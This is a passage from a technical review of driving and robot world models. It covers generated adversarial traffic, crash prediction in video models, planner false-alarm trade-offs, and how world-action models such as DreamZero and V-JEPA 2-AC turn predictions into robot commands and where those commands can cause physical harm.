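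If an oncoming car swerved across the centre line in one simulated encounter in ten, the policy would learn to stop for oncoming cars. On a real road, where such swerves are far rarer than one in 1,000, nearly all of these stops would be needless, and they could cause rear-end collisions. This is an inference, because the studies of CTG, CTG++ and CNeVA evaluated the simulated traffic and did not measure how cautious a policy becomes after training in it.

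STRIVE, from 2022, deliberately creates conflicts. As Zhong and colleagues describe it in their CTG paper, it searches the latent space of a trained trajectory predictor for near-collisions. One general way to write such a search is

z* = argmin_z [d(z) − λ log p(z)],

where z is a latent that stands for one possible future, d(z) is the smallest distance between the tested car and another road user in that future, and p(z) is how probable the future is in ordinary traffic. With λ near zero, the search accepts any movement that causes a crash. A large λ keeps the traffic ordinary but may produce no conflict at all.

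A plausible attack can still be useless as a test of braking if no policy could stop in time. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 6.25 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 8 metres per second squared, so every policy fails if the search places the child five metres ahead.

CNeVA offers milder control, with settings for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Its development shows that scores for such controls can be misleading. One objective rewarded lower speeds, and an early version scored very well on it by making most road users stop. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. The road-keeping control improved the score used in training but did not reduce how far vehicles strayed off the road.

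### Telling a planned violation from a mistake

The review *World Models* illustrates two faults in generated traffic. In a scene from TrafficGen, several vehicles start and travel outside the drivable area. In another, which the review attributes to CTG, a car stays in the traffic lanes but seriously breaks the traffic rules. The review cites the LCTGen paper for this scene, so LCTGen may have produced it instead. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such faults occur. Lu, Zhu and Wang report that 32.5% of road users in unsteered traffic from CNeVA, a more recent model, were off the road, compared with about 17% in the recordings.

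A car that starts on the pavement is usually easy to reject, but rule-breaking is harder to deal with because a good test may require it. If an engineer requests a car that runs a red light and it hits the ego vehicle, the collision is evidence about how well the policy handles crossing traffic. If the generator produces the same movement by mistake in a test of ordinary driving, the collision makes the policy look more dangerous than it is. If the engineer requests a violation but the simulated car stops at the light, the policy passes without being tested on the violation. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports such mismatches in its simulated drivers, which don't always behave as their "aggressive" and "cautious" labels suggest.

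One solution is to record the planned violation before the run, including the vehicle, the rule and the time. Software can then compute temporal-logic scores for the finished trajectories, and accept the test only if the planned rule has a negative score and all the others are positive. CTG's requested collision would fail this check because it happened off the road. The check should include measures that did not steer the generator, since CNeVA's early version shows that a good steering score can hide a bad simulation. (Some systems also use logical rules to limit a real car's actions while it drives.)

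*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) applies a similar principle to tests in which the ego vehicle must cross a gap in oncoming traffic. If the actual traffic differs from the declared traffic, the researchers exclude that variant and record the evidence. They also measure the usable gap from the traffic alone, so the policy's behaviour doesn't affect the standard. A policy gets credit for crossing cleanly when the gap is long enough and for waiting when it is too short. It gets no credit for waiting at a usable gap, so the results show when a policy is needlessly cautious.

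Real drivers sometimes run red lights, so a single unplanned red-light violation in generated traffic can't show that the generator is faulty. Engineers have to compare how often violations occur in generated traffic and in recordings of real traffic, and for rare violations that takes far more than 32 futures.

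## Generating the car's own driving actions

Errors in modeling the ego vehicle's own steering and braking are more dangerous than errors in modeling other road users, because they can cause a crash rather than spoil a test. World models contribute to these actions in several ways. MILE (2022) uses prediction to help train the latent state from which its policy drives. Doe-1 and DrivingGPT each use a single network to generate both future scenes and driving actions. Planners such as Drive-WM generate a future for each candidate path, then score those futures to choose a path.

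### Driving from a latent state

Hu, Corrado and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving*, trained MILE to copy an expert driver in the CARLA simulator. The expert was a program that received a labelled overhead view of each scene directly from the simulator. MILE itself receives only front-camera images, the car's speed and a small route map. Its encoder estimates how far away each part of the image is, arranges the image features on an overhead grid and compresses them into a short vector. A recurrent state-space model then carries the situation forward:

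hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ~ N(μ(hₜ₊₁, aₜ), σ(hₜ₊₁, aₜ))

aₜ = π(hₜ, sₜ).

Here h is the memory, s is a latent of 512 numbers, and π is the policy, which outputs acceleration and steering. Leaving out weights, the training loss is

L = ‖o − ô‖² + CE(y, ŷ) + |a − â| + KL(q ‖ p).

The first three terms compare the camera image o, the overhead map y and the expert's action a with the model's versions. The last term matches the latent distribution q, which uses the next frame, with the prediction p, which doesn't, as in other recurrent state-space models. Because p uses the policy's action instead of the expert's, it matches q only if the model predicts both what the expert will do and how the scene will develop.

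MILE samples its latents to avoid averaging several good manoeuvres. Averaging an early and a late lane change, for example, would make the car drive along the lane marking.

Hu and colleagues tested MILE in closed loop, in a town and weather absent from its training data. CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. Higher is better in every column.

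| System | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAV (previous best) | 46.5 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| MILE from a single frame, no dynamics | 59.6 | 94.5 | 64.7 |
| MILE without the KL term | 63.3 | 91.5 | 68.7 |
| MILE | 61.1 | 97.4 | 63.0 |
| Expert | 88.4 | 97.6 | 90.5 |

MILE beat the previous best by 31%, but the table provides little evidence that its predictions caused the improvement. The version that drove from a single frame did almost as well as the full model, and the version without the KL term did slightly better. With three runs each, these differences are within the noise. Prediction did seem to improve a more detailed reward that also counts lane position and speed, which rose from 6,630 for the single-frame version to 7,621. MILE still scores below the expert, almost entirely because of infractions.

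Hu and colleagues withheld the camera images for parts of the drive, so the policy had to act on predicted latents. It drove just as well without images for up to 30% of the drive, which is better evidence that the predictions are useful. However, MILE never compares the predicted futures of different actions. Hu and colleagues left such planning as an open problem because MILE has no reward function to score those futures.

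The 2024 review *World Models* shows MILE failing at a merge. The reviewers placed two cars at a T-junction in CARLA, each controlled by its own MILE agent. One tried to turn right into the lane the other was approaching in, and they collided 3.2 seconds after starting. The review attributes such failures to world models that misjudge the behaviour and intentions of other road users in rare or unseen situations. That is plausible, because each car's best action depended on whether the other would give way, and MILE had presumably never met another copy of itself in training. But the review doesn't report what either model predicted, so the policy may have been at fault. The reviewers also searched for critical starting positions, so the crash doesn't show how often MILE fails at merges.

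### One network for scenes and actions

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *DrivingGPT*, turn camera frames and driving actions into tokens and alternate them, so that one transformer continues the video and plans the path by predicting the next token. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Doe-1*, insert a written description of the scene before each action:

oₜ → dₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁ → dₜ₊₁ → …

At the crossing, Doe-1 would take in the front-camera frame as 1,024 tokens, describe the parked van in words, output the car's displacement and change of heading for the next half-second, and then generate the next frame. Doe-1 gives each two-centimetre step its own token, and neighbouring steps have similar embeddings, because an ordinary text tokeniser would not preserve how close 2.62 metres is to 2.64 metres.

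In this sequence, Doe-1 generates an action before it generates the consequences. Zheng and colleagues defend this order by arguing that human drivers can predict how traffic will respond but usually act without doing so. If a child is about to step into the road, though, Doe-1 will already have generated its action by the time it generates the frame that shows her.

Doe-1 can also answer written questions about what would happen if the car followed a given path, such as a collision or running a red light. On a public set of such questions, its precision averaged 54.5% and its recall 54.0%, so it missed nearly half of the outcomes it should have named. That is too many for a safety check.

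Doe-1's planning figures come from an open-loop test on recorded nuScenes drives, although the paper's title describes closed-loop driving. Averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead, its planned positions were 1.26 metres from the recorded ones, and 0.53% of its paths hit something. UniAD, an older system that uses surround cameras and more detailed labels, did better, at 1.03 metres and 0.31%. The distance measure is also a poor guide to safety at a crossing, because it counts stopping a metre too early and a metre too late as equal errors.

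One of Doe-1's experiments shows how errors can build up. The model plans several moves at each step, but its later steps normally have access only to the first. When Zheng and colleagues left the old plans visible in full, the average error rose to 2.83 metres and the collision rate to 2.72%.

More recent designs let predictions influence the action. According to the 2026 survey *World Models*, LCDrive alternates between proposing actions and predicting their results in latent space before it chooses a path. FutureX saves computation by running its latent world model only when the scene is complex. This depends on recognising complexity correctly, and a quiet street may well look simple even when a parked van is hiding a child.

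### Scoring predicted futures

Given candidate paths τ⁽ᵏ⁾ and their generated futures x̂⁽ᵏ⁾, Drive-WM and ReSim pick

k* = argmaxₖ R(x̂⁽ᵏ⁾, τ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where R is the reward.

ReSim's results came from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. A policy receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path for the next few seconds, which NAVSIM's evaluator then scores in a simulation where other road users don't react to the car. The official metric is the predictive driver model score (PDMS), which has the form

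PDMS = S × (5·TTC + 5·P + 2·C) / 12.

TTC measures the safety margin in time, P measures progress and C measures comfort, each from 0 to 1. S is a safety gate that multiplies the rest of the score, so a path with S = 0 scores 0 however smooth it is. A path that stops needlessly but is otherwise perfect loses only the progress term and scores 7/12, or 0.58.

In NAVSIM, the policy's path doesn't change what it observes next, so the test is not closed-loop in the sense used here. ReSim's PDMS of 86.6 out of 100 therefore can't be compared with MILE's 61.1 in CARLA. MILE had to continue from wherever its own driving had taken it, so it could get into situations that no careful driver had recorded.

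### Generated futures that leave out the crash

The November 2026 preprint *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested whether world models generate the dangerous futures that a planner needs. The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also adapted Stable Video Diffusion into what they call a neutral world model. They trained it on ordinary nuScenes driving and on MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. After they repeated clips of turns to balance the data, 41% of the training samples showed crashes.

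The neutral model takes one camera frame and four waypoints of the ego vehicle's path, and generates 25 frames, or about four seconds. The second stage of training gives extra weight to other road users, who often fill only a small part of the image:

L = E[λ Σ (1 + q·A)(ẑ − z)²].

Here z is the latent of the real video, ẑ is the prediction and λ depends on the noise level. A is large inside the boxes around road users, and q is 1 when those boxes are available and 0 otherwise. In the tests below, the model received no boxes, so it had to predict how other road users would move.

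The main test used 100 MM-AU accidents that involved the car with the camera, none of them from the training set. Predictions started about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact, and each model received the real frame and the real path. People labelled every video as showing a collision or not, without knowing which model had generated it. The researchers ran the same check on clips without collisions.

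| Share of videos with a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real accidents, 0.5 s before impact (100) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Safe clips from MM-AU (50) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Safe clips from nuScenes (100) | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

The gap between the neutral model and GEM on real accidents is far too large to be chance. The 95% interval is about 78% to 92% for the neutral model and 7% to 20% for GEM. The false-collision rate of 8% is much less certain because it represents only four of 50 clips, and its interval is 3% to 19%.

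The researchers also sorted the videos in which the collision failed to happen, for the predictions that started 0.5 seconds before impact. Vista and GEM avoided the crash in four ways:

- The ego vehicle left the path it had been given, for example by stopping short. This was the most common way for both models.
- The gap stopped closing, because the other vehicle kept pace with the ego vehicle or the whole scene froze.
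- The other road user swerved or changed speed.
- The other road user faded from view.

The first two accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In one accident, the car collided with a van that crossed in front of it. Vista made the van disappear, while GEM stopped the car. GEM's error is a failure of action fidelity, which makes holding speed look as safe as braking to a planner.

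Vista and GEM differ from the neutral model both in their exposure to crashes and in their exposure to similar footage, because the neutral model had trained on other videos from the same accident collection. The neutral model rarely generated false collisions on safe MM-AU clips, so it doesn't simply generate a crash whenever a video looks like MM-AU. But those clips came from the earliest part of each video, before anything unusual had happened, so they don't show how the model handles a near miss, in which two cars close in on each other and one brakes in time.

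The real path may also have revealed the outcome. Its four waypoints fall roughly 0.8 to 3.3 seconds after the prediction starts, so when the prediction starts 0.5 seconds before impact, all four describe the car's movement after the crash. A model trained on crashes could predict a collision from a path that ends abruptly or jerks sideways. A planner's candidate paths contain no such clues, so 86% may overstate the share of collisions the model would detect in use.

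### Choosing between two paths

The preprint's decision tests avoid this problem because their candidate paths were not recorded in accidents. The first test used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, disagreed. In each scene, one policy's path had a PDMS above 0.9 and the other's had one below 0.2. Each policy had the higher-scoring path in half of the scenes. Each world model generated a future for each path, and the same reward function scored all the futures.

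Choosing with Vista's futures gave an average PDMS of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the neutral model's. An oracle that always chose the better path would have scored 0.959. Because the two paths' scores were far apart in every scene, these averages imply that the neutral model led to the right choice about four times out of five, and Vista about six times out of ten, which is not much better than chance.

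The reward has the same form as PDMS, but the planner has to calculate it from the generated video. A detector finds road users in the frames and estimates their distance from the car. If one comes within half a metre at time t, the gate becomes

S = 0.5 · t/4,

so a conflict after one second reduces the reward to an eighth of what it would otherwise be. The progress term depends on a further prediction, in which the car carries on as before. If that prediction contains a conflict, slower paths score higher on progress, and otherwise faster ones do. A pedestrian missing from the generated video therefore distorts the choice twice. Carrying on escapes the safety penalty, and braking loses points for slow progress.

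For the second test, the researchers used an electric research van on a controlled route in Wisconsin. In six trials, they pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the van's path, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle and sometimes with snow on the ground. A human operator drove the van at about 2 to 4 metres per second and braked for the dummy. From each recording, the researchers chose five frames from before the crossing, when the van should keep going, and five response frames, when it should brake.

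Vista led to the right choice in all 30 of the earlier frames but in only 30% of the response frames, while the neutral model did so in 90% of the earlier frames and all of the response frames. In one pedestrian example, the reward based on the neutral model's predicted futures was 0.06 for carrying on and 0.98 for braking. With Vista's futures, carrying on scored higher than braking, 0.75 to 0.59, because the dummy stayed at a nearly constant distance in the video even though the van was meant to be approaching it.

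The neutral model made three mistakes, each time braking in the last frame before the dummy began to cross. The preprint calls these errors conservative, which is fair at walking pace on a closed route. But they suggest that false alarms cluster in ambiguous moments, which the safe MM-AU clips mostly leave out.

The trials are a useful but small check that the method works with a different camera. Frames from the same trial resemble each other, so the results are closer to six observations than to 30. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%. In the response frames, the dummy had already begun to enter the van's path, so a simple rule to brake for any pedestrian in front of the car would probably have passed too. The trials did not test the much harder task of predicting that a child might step out from behind a van.

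Neither test put the world model in control of a car. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video on a workstation GPU, whereas MILE can make 43 decisions a second. The car at the crossing would travel 230 metres before the first video was ready. The planner also generates only one future per path. It would need about 60 per path to allow for the one-in-twenty child, and generating those for two paths would take 46 minutes at the current speed.

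The tests are also easier than real planning because they involve only two candidates. Suppose ten of a planner's candidate paths lead to a collision and the world model misses each collision independently with probability 0.14. The chance that at least one dangerous path looks safe is then 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or 78%. The planner may well choose such a path, since it picks the path with the highest score.

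### Missed collisions and needless braking

On a real road, nearly all candidate actions are safe, so even a small rate of false collisions produces many false alarms. If b is the share of candidate actions that lead to a collision, r is the share of those that the model catches, and f is the false-alarm rate, then

P(collision | alarm) = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

Suppose that one candidate action in 1,000 leads to a collision. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are dangerous, and a model with 86% recall catches 86 of them. If it also flags 8% of the safe candidates, the rate on safe MM-AU clips, it raises 7,992 false alarms, and only about 1% of its alarms are true. If it flags 1% of them, the upper limit on nuScenes, it raises 999 false alarms, and about 8% of its alarms are true.

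A planner that checked one path per second and braked at every alarm would brake needlessly about every 12 seconds at the higher rate and every 100 seconds at the lower one. In practice, neighbouring frames would often produce the same error, so the planner would brake less often but for longer each time.

A planner can still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. If a collision is again 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the planner should stop whenever the chance of a collision is above one in 1,000. At the higher false-alarm rate, an alarm raises that chance to about one in 94, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 6,600. The planner should therefore stop when there is an alarm and keep going when there isn't, even though 99% of its stops will be unnecessary.

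This calculation counts a needless stop only as an inconvenience, but hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. At the higher rate, the planner makes 93 needless stops for each collision it catches. If more than one in 93 of those stops led to a crash, braking at every alarm would cause more crashes than it prevented. At the lower rate, the break-even point is one in 12. Cutting false alarms therefore improves safety as well as comfort.

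The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.09% for half of the alarms to be true. To show with 95% confidence that a model had achieved this, researchers would need about 3,500 safe clips with no false collisions, but the preprint used 150.

Late alarms are also less useful than early ones. Half a second before impact, the car at the crossing is five metres from the child, too close to stop. Hard braking would reduce the speed at impact to about 4.5 metres per second, which could save her life. Recall two seconds before impact is therefore more important for planning than the 86% recall at half a second, though earlier predictions are less certain.

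For this reason, an early alarm shouldn't always trigger hard braking. If the car slows gently from 10 to 8 metres per second when a conflict first looks possible, its emergency stopping distance falls from 6.25 to 4 metres. A false alarm then delays the car only briefly, and the driver behind has time to react.

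## Generating robot actions

A car can usually slow down and keep its distance when a possible conflict appears ahead, but a robot arm has to touch things to do its work, and its commands have to specify how. A typical command has seven numbers, with three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. Engineers have four main ways to turn camera images into such commands: copying demonstrations, deriving commands from a generated video, generating video and commands together, or using predicted latents to search for a movement that reaches a goal.

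### Copying demonstrations

RT-1, Octo and OpenVLA, now mainly of historical interest, learned to imitate recorded demonstrations. For policies that produce commands one after another, Lu and colleagues give the form

p(a₁, …, a_H | o, ℓ) = ∏ₖ p(aₖ | o, ℓ, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁),

where o is the recent observations, ℓ is the instruction and H is the length of the *action chunk*, the short sequence of commands that a policy generates at once. OpenVLA represents commands as discrete tokens, which costs some precision. Newer policies such as π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T models generate continuous commands by flow matching.

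Generating actions in chunks keeps movements coherent and, as Hou and colleagues note, reduces the build-up of errors. But the arm may still be acting on an old image near the end of a long chunk. Chunk lengths vary widely. The version of Octo that *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses for comparison plans four actions ahead, while some recent models generate 32 or 48.

Current direct policies can run more than 20 times a second on a consumer GPU. But if a policy closes the gripper beside a cup, the first sign of the error is the missed grasp. The policy may correct itself after the next image if its training data included similar recoveries.

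### Deriving commands from a generated video

AVDC derives the arm's movements from the apparent motion, or optical flow, in its generated video. Many of its successors replace the flow calculation with a learned inverse dynamics model. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this approach in which the choice of commands takes every possible future video into account. A robot that generates a single video acts on only one of these futures, including any errors in it, such as a misplaced cup.

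Their own version of this design, Fast-WAM-IDM, takes the current camera images and an instruction, generates nine video frames and derives 32 commands from them. Each chunk of commands takes 810 milliseconds to generate. Hou and colleagues describe a general move from such two-part systems towards models that combine prediction and action more closely, although researchers still build both.

### Generating video and commands together

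*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, NVIDIA's world-action model, which removes noise from future video and commands in the same network. The model takes up to 6.6 seconds of video, an instruction and the robot's joint readings. It returns 1.6 seconds of video and, for a two-armed robot, 48 commands at 30 per second.

A basic version took 5.7 seconds to generate each chunk, far too long to control an arm. Running parts of the calculation in parallel, reusing earlier results and reducing the number of denoising steps cut this to about 150 milliseconds on two GB200 data-centre GPUs. The robot carries out the latest chunk while the model generates the next, so it keeps moving. A new chunk is ready about seven times a second.

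After the arm moves, real camera frames replace the generated ones in the model's memory. This prevents the drift that affects long rollouts, but it can't correct a wrong prediction before the arm acts. Ye and colleagues report that most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the generated video, and that the commands followed the video.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) adapts a smaller video model, with 2 billion parameters, without changing its architecture. It represents the robot's other inputs and outputs as extra frames in the video. For a robot with three cameras, the sequence has 11 latent frames, including the current images and joint readings, the action chunk, the images and joint readings expected at the end of the chunk, and a value. To fit the action chunk into a latent frame, *Cosmos Policy* rescales its numbers and repeats them until they fill the frame.

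The value estimates how well the task will end from the predicted state s′:

V(s′) = E[γⁿ R],

where R is the final reward, from 0 to 1, n is the number of steps left and γ is a discount factor. Cosmos Policy can act directly and ignore the prediction. It can also generate several action chunks, predict where each leads and carry out the one with the highest value. Planning in this way raised the average completion rate by 12.5% on two difficult tasks with a real robot.

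Demonstrations show almost only successes, so to make planning work, the researchers first had to record the policy's own attempts, including failures. They used these attempts to refine the model's predictions and kept the original version of the model to propose actions. The model still predicts only the end of each chunk, so it generates no frames of the movement in between, when the arm might hit an object.

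### Searching through predicted latents

V-JEPA 2-AC contains no policy. An engineer supplies an image of the goal, and a planner searches for movements that should make the camera's view resemble it. The model's developers kept the V-JEPA 2 video encoder fixed and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID. The predictor takes the current latent z, the arm's pose s and a sequence of movements, and the planner minimises

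E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁.

P is the predicted latent after T movements, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences from the goal latent.

To see how the choice works, suppose a latent has only two numbers instead of 360,448. The first is the gripper's distance from the cup in centimetres, and the second is how far the cup has moved. The goal image shows the gripper around an undisturbed cup, so its latent is (0, 0).

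- Movement A goes straight towards the cup. The model predicts that the fingers will end one centimetre from the right position and push the cup three centimetres, giving (1, 3). The energy is 1 + 3 = 4.
- Movement B rises and comes down over the cup. It ends two centimetres from the right position without touching the cup, giving (2, 0). The energy is 2.

The planner chooses B. But if the model wrongly predicts that the cup will stay still when the fingers push it, the result for A becomes (1, 0), with an energy of 1. The planner then chooses A, and the real arm hits the cup. Zhao and colleagues measured this fault in generated robot videos.

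The planner uses the cross-entropy method to compare many sequences of movements. It samples sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those with the lowest energy, moves the distribution towards them and repeats. It then returns the distribution's mean. If good routes pass on both sides of a glass, their mean may pass through the glass, although the distribution usually settles on one side after further rounds.

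The robot carries out only the first movement, of at most about 13 centimetres, before the planner takes a new image and searches again. This limits how far the arm can move on one bad prediction. Each action takes about 16 seconds to plan, so the method suits a table where nothing else moves.

| System | Main inputs | Commands per prediction | Time per prediction | Effect of a wrong prediction |
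|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo, in the V-JEPA 2 comparison | Recent images, goal image | 4 | — | A wrong movement, with no forecast to check |
| Fast-WAM-IDM | Current images, instruction | 32 | 0.81 s | Commands follow the faulty video |
| DreamZero | Recent video, instruction, joint readings | 48, or 1.6 s | About 0.15 s at its fastest | Commands follow the faulty video until a new chunk arrives |
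| Cosmos Policy with planning | Current images, instruction, joint readings | One chunk per candidate | — | A failing candidate may get the highest value |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Current image, goal image, arm pose | A sequence, of which the arm uses the first | About 16 s | The search may choose a movement that only appears to reach the goal |

### Does predicting the future improve the actions?

World-action models could work better than direct policies because they learn how objects move by predicting video, or because the predictions help them choose actions at run time. Zhang and colleagues describe a design that separates these two effects by using video prediction only as an extra training objective. Yuan and colleagues built such a model, Fast-WAM, and compared it with three close variants. All four used the same pretrained video model and robot data.

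The simulated tests were RoboTwin and LIBERO. RoboTwin covered more than 50 two-armed tasks, with 100 trials per task in both plain and randomised scenes. LIBERO covered 40 tasks, with 2,000 trials in total. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Video and commands generated together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Video first, then commands | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Video prediction in training only (Fast-WAM) | 91.8 | 97.6 |
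| No video prediction | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Removing the video objective lowered the success rate by eight points on RoboTwin and four on LIBERO. There were too many trials for chance to explain these drops, though a second training run might give somewhat different figures. When a real robot folded towels, success fell to 10% without the objective, and every version with it did far better. Generating video at run time, by contrast, made almost no difference in the simulations.

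Those simulated tests mostly used conditions similar to the training data. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions. They changed the camera position, lighting, object layout and other features of LIBERO scenes, reduced the number of demonstrations, and tested tasks the models had not been trained on. They also built Simple-WAM, which processes future frames of pure noise in a single pass and never turns them into video.

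| Success rate on LIBERO (%) | Future video generated at run time | Future left out at run time | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 97.8 | 96.9 | — |
| Changed scenes, cameras or instructions | 67.7 | 53.8 | 79.5 |
| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 97.0 | 88.5 | 97.2 |
| New tasks | 6.3 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| New tasks, with video of them but no commands | 69.9 | 5.9 | 73.6 |

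The first row confirms Yuan and colleagues' finding, and the others show its limits. A model that doesn't predict the future at run time does almost as well on familiar tasks but loses much of its ability to handle new conditions. The gap is largest in the last row, where both models had trained on video of the new tasks, but only the one whose commands depended on predicted frames could use that video to perform them.

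It's surprising that pure noise is enough. This is probably because the first pass of a network trained to remove noise from video has to predict roughly what should happen next, and the part that generates commands can use this prediction before any clear picture exists. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros, success on new tasks in one set fell from 97.2% to 9.8%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from extra computation.

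DreamZero's results seem at first to conflict with this, but Ye and colleagues reduced the denoising steps for both video and commands, whereas Zhou and colleagues still used ten steps for the commands. When Ye and colleagues went from four steps to one, DreamZero's average progress in clearing a table fell from 83% to 52%. After they trained it to generate clean commands from noisy video, it averaged 74% with one step. These figures are approximate because each task had only ten attempts. *Efficient-WAM* (2026) also found in its own comparison that models did better when they could use the predicted future to generate commands.

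Zhou and colleagues then tested the models on a real two-armed robot, with 30 trials per task. Under changed lighting, layouts and backgrounds, Simple-WAM scored 69.2%, compared with 25.2% for the model that left out the future. On a new task that Simple-WAM had seen only on video, it scored 87.8%, compared with 10.0% for the other model. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance, but all the models had the same 5-billion-parameter base and no large-scale robot pretraining.

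Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with direct policies trained on the same 500 hours of robot data. Each model made 80 attempts at familiar kinds of task and 80 at new ones, always in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects.

| Average task progress | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best direct policy with earlier robot training | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| Direct policies without earlier robot training | Near zero | Below 1% |

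This is strong evidence that DreamZero handled varied data better, but weaker evidence about why. The direct policies started from models trained mainly on still images and text, so they differed from DreamZero in much more than the prediction objective. The progress measure also counts partly finished tasks. On a second robot, DreamZero completed nine of 40 attempts at new tasks (22.5%), compared with five of 40 (12.5%) for GR00T N1.6 and three of 40 (7.5%) for π0.5. These differences could be due to chance.

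Training on large amounts of robot data can matter as much as predicting the future. In Yuan and colleagues' towel test, a pretrained π0.5 had the highest success rate and the shortest completion time. It also scored 84.4% on the changed LIBERO scenes, above Simple-WAM's 79.5%. Prediction helps when robot data is limited, but it is not yet known whether it helps as much after very large-scale robot training.

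Simple-WAM runs almost four times as fast as the version that generates video, so the robot can react sooner. The drawback for safety is that engineers and automatic checks get no video of what the robot is about to do.

### Rewards written by language models

Some systems learn actions by trial and error in a simulator, which requires tasks and rewards. RoboGen uses a language model to propose tasks, set up simulated scenes for them and break them into steps. The model can also write the rewards. Eureka, which focuses on rewards, has a language model write several versions of the reward code, trains a policy in the simulator with each version, and returns the results to the language model, which writes improved versions.

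For putting a glass on a shelf, a simple reward might be

r = −‖x_gripper − x_glass‖ − ‖x_glass − x_shelf‖,

where each x is a position. This reward gets the glass to the shelf, but it contains no term for force. If the glass weighs 300 grams and its coefficient of friction with the fingers is 0.5, each of two fingers has to press with about 3 newtons to hold it. A policy that presses with 5 newtons and one that presses with 50 get the same reward, even if the second would break the glass.

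The reward can even encourage rough handling. If the simulator adds it up at every step, a policy earns more by reaching the shelf sooner. Moving faster makes impacts worse, since doubling the speed quadruples the energy. An engineer can subtract a penalty such as λ·max(0, F − F_max), where λ is the penalty's weight, F is the contact force and F_max is a safe limit. This works only if the limit suits the object and the simulator calculates force accurately. A policy also can't learn from breaking a glass unless the simulator models breakage.

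### How wrong actions cause harm

A robot can carry out a movement well but on the wrong object. Ye and colleagues saw pretrained direct policies reach for objects and try to grasp them regardless of the instruction. If a robot told to bring an empty cup lifts one full of hot tea, a smooth grasp makes the situation worse. In a world-action model, this mistake can start in the generated video, and every later command will look consistent with that video.

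*AffordanceWAM* (2026) points out that ordinary video predictions don't explicitly mark which objects and contact areas matter to a task. Its model also generates heat maps to mark them. A separate check could compare the marked object with the requested one before the arm moves, although a heat map can be wrong too.

Grasp timing is hard to infer from video. DreamZero's training video has five frames a second, while its two-armed robot receives 30 commands a second, or six per frame. Between frames, a gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second travels four centimetres. Two grasps can therefore match the same frames even if one closes around a cup and the other closes too early and knocks it over.

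Force is even harder to infer from video. A video of a hand holding a paper cup gently can look much like one in which the cup is about to collapse. V-JEPA 2-AC's commands specify changes in position, orientation and gripper opening, but not force. If the commanded opening is narrower than the cup allows, the gripper's motors keep pressing unless a lower-level controller limits them. Lu and colleagues mention models that add touch or sound because cameras show contact poorly.

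The same omission matters when a robot touches a person. DreamZero made 59.2% progress on shaking hands, one of its new tasks, but that score doesn't measure how hard the robot squeezed.

A planner that scores only the final state can also choose actions that cause collisions along the way. V-JEPA 2-AC's energy compares the goal with the predicted state at the end of the sequence. If the arm brushes a person's shoulder or hits a chair outside the camera's view, the contact adds nothing to the energy as long as the predicted final state still matches the goal. Adding a collision penalty at every predicted step would help, but only if the model represents the person or chair and predicts the contact.

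Delay can make an accurate prediction harmful. Suppose a person starts reaching towards the cup at one metre per second just after the camera has taken a frame. Their hand moves 15 centimetres during DreamZero's 150 milliseconds of calculation and 81 centimetres during Fast-WAM-IDM's 810 milliseconds, which is far enough to reach the gripper from across a small table. Meanwhile, the arm may still be following commands generated for an empty workspace.

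If a calculation takes longer than the current chunk lasts, the arm runs out of commands. DreamZero's robot has up to 1.6 seconds before this happens. Longer chunks allow more time for the calculation, but the arm may also act on old information for longer.

A world-action model can generate video and commands that disagree. For example, the video may show the gripper lifting a cup while the commands would send the real gripper past it. A person who checks only the video would approve the movement. Ye and colleagues report that the video and commands agree closely in DreamZero, but an action can still be unsafe when they agree, because both can contain the same error.

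*SelfWAM* (2026) describes a way to test whether predicted video follows the commands. The researchers keep the image, instruction and random noise the same, shift the joint commands by up to 0.1 radians, and compare the predicted videos. A 0.1-radian shift in a joint 60 centimetres from the gripper moves the gripper about six centimetres. If the gripper in the video doesn't move in the corresponding direction, the video can't be relied on to show what the commands will do.

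After the robot moves, software can also check the predicted frames against the real ones. A growing difference would suggest that the model is wrong about the situation. DreamZero discards its predicted frames when the real ones arrive, so engineers would have to add this check. The check would also come too late to prevent the first bad contact.

### When stopping is dangerous

For a car on a quiet street, stopping is often a reasonable fallback. It removes the car's kinetic energy, and a parked car stays where it is without further control. There are exceptions, such as stopping on a railway crossing, but engineers can describe many of them in advance.

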